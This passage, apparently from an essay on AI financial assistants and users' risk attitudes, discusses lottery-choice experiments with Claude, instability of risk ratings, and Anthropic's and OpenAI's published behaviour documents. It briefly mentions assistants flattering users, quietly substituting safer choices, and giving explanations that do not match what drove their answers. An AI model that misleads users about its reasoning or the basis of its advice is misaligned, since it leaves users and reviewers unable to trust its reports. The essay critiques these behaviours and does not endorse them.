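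Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment is compatible with the findings of Clatterbuck and colleagues, even though past choices predicted 74% of new ones and written instructions only 71%. Clatterbuck and colleagues want to know how someone behaves in life, whereas Ellis and Huang predicted further lottery choices. A participant's habits with lotteries could help predict her next lottery choice even if they had nothing to do with how she invests her pension. Ellis and Huang's lotteries also paid real money, so the objection to imaginary choices doesn't apply, and their participants wrote instructions about lotteries rather than rating their general willingness to take risks.

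The experiment casts some doubt on the argument for coarse classes. The conventional model with a single coefficient of risk aversion predicted about as well as Claude did from the same 13 choices, so overfitting can't have been severe. But Ellis and Huang didn't try sorting the same people into classes, which might have worked just as well.

Ratings are also unstable. In the Swiss and German study, over a third of people changed their rating by at least two points within six months. In the five-class scheme, a change that large puts a user in a different class unless she moves between 4 and 6. Some smaller changes leave the class the same, but others have an outsized effect. For example, a user who goes from 6 to 7 would reach the airport an hour later.

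A general rating also misses much of a person's attitude to risk in any one area of life. In the German survey, a single factor accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes across areas such as driving, health and money. Researchers could find out which evidence an investment assistant should use by collecting ratings, written descriptions, lottery choices and financial records from the same people, and comparing how well each predicts their later investments. Even then, a user might want an assistant to follow the attitude she states rather than the one her choices show, and Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open which it should follow.

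### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it to train its models. Under the document, Claude may express concern when a user decides on "a risky personal venture" but "should also respect that this is the person’s decision to make". Anthropic also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Together, these passages support investing the user's own $5,000 and refusing to gamble with her partner's half.

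Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts without instructions. In Anthropic's view, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more to blame than one who does so because the client told him to. By that standard, a developer needs a stronger justification for an agent that takes bold risks by default than for one that does so at the user's request. On flattery, Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and to avoid "giving empty validation".

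OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, it promised to explain how a model "balances user autonomy with precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse". Under that version, the assistant should not agree with everything and may push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. It should not be "a sponge that doles out praise", in a phrase The Decoder quoted. Naftiko's directory entry *OpenAI Model Spec* links to an October 2025 revision, so the current wording may differ.

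Ellis and Huang suggest that Claude favoured written instructions because Anthropic trains it to put a user's stated goals first. Claude's constitution only partly supports this. Claude should respect a user's decisions under it, but also consider her final goals and long-term wellbeing, and Anthropic rejects "naive instruction-following". A model trained on the constitution could reasonably treat a user's past choices as better evidence of her goals than a hasty instruction.

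Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies intend their models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI calls its own test of whether models follow the Model Spec a "low-resolution view", with few prompts for such a broad document and mostly simple, everyday situations. A model also can't work out which gamble suits a cautious user just from her right to make her own decisions.

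### Three complaints about an assistant's advice

A user, or someone her decision affects, might complain that an assistant should not have followed her preference, that it followed the preference badly, or that it presented the preference as its own judgment. Each complaint can be justified without the others, and each has a different remedy.

An assistant should not follow a preference if that would impose a loss on someone who hasn't agreed to it, or if no attitude to risk could justify the choice. It should also check that the preference is the user's own, unlike the models that copied strangers' taste in invented currencies. It has to find out who would bear the loss and how much they can afford to lose, as suitability rules require of human advisers. If it refuses to follow the preference, it should tell the user, because quietly choosing something safer would leave her believing that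 it had done what she asked.

Suppose instead that a cautious user asks about B, the 50% chance of $1,100, and the assistant recommends a sure $250 "because you are cautious". The assistant was right to consider her caution, but if her r is 0.5, she should take B. Showing the calculation would expose the mistake. But she never gave a value for r, so the assistant should also state its assumption and tell her what would reverse the advice. It could say: "I'd take the gamble, assuming you would want more than $250 to give it up. If you would settle for less, I'd take the $250." She can check this against her own feelings without knowing any theory.

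If the offer were $300 instead of $250, people with typical levels of caution would disagree about the better choice, so the assistant should ask the user how much she would accept before recommending anything. When one gamble dominates the other, the assistant can recommend it without assuming anything about her. Anthropic considers unnecessary caveats a fault, and they would not help her in this case.

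The calculation an assistant shows may not be what produced its recommendation, since models' explanations often don't match the features that drive their answers. The calculation is still useful, because the user can check whether the arithmetic supports the advice.

An assistant can also follow a user's preference correctly and still mislead her about where the advice came from. Suppose a risk-seeking user has to choose between a certain $500 and gamble B, which suits her. If the assistant calls B "the smarter option", she may take this as independent endorsement of her taste for risk, when the assistant has only applied her preference. She might then take a larger risk than she otherwise would, or pass the advice on to a cautious friend who should take the $500.

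The assistant should state how its advice depends on the user's risk attitude, such as by saying, "Because you enjoy taking chances, I'd choose the gamble. Someone more cautious should take the $500." Anthropic's honesty rules allow Claude to answer within a framework without endorsing it, as long as the context makes the framework clear. For example, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot. In a long conversation, the context may not be enough, because a user who mentioned her boldness twenty messages ago may not connect it with the recommendation.

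The condition also matters to anyone who reviews the advice. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, Anthropic's usage policy requires that a qualified person be able to review Claude's recommendations about someone's finances. A reviewer who sees only "buy the aggressive fund" can't tell whether the recommendation reflects the client's attitude to risk, the model's default or a mistake.
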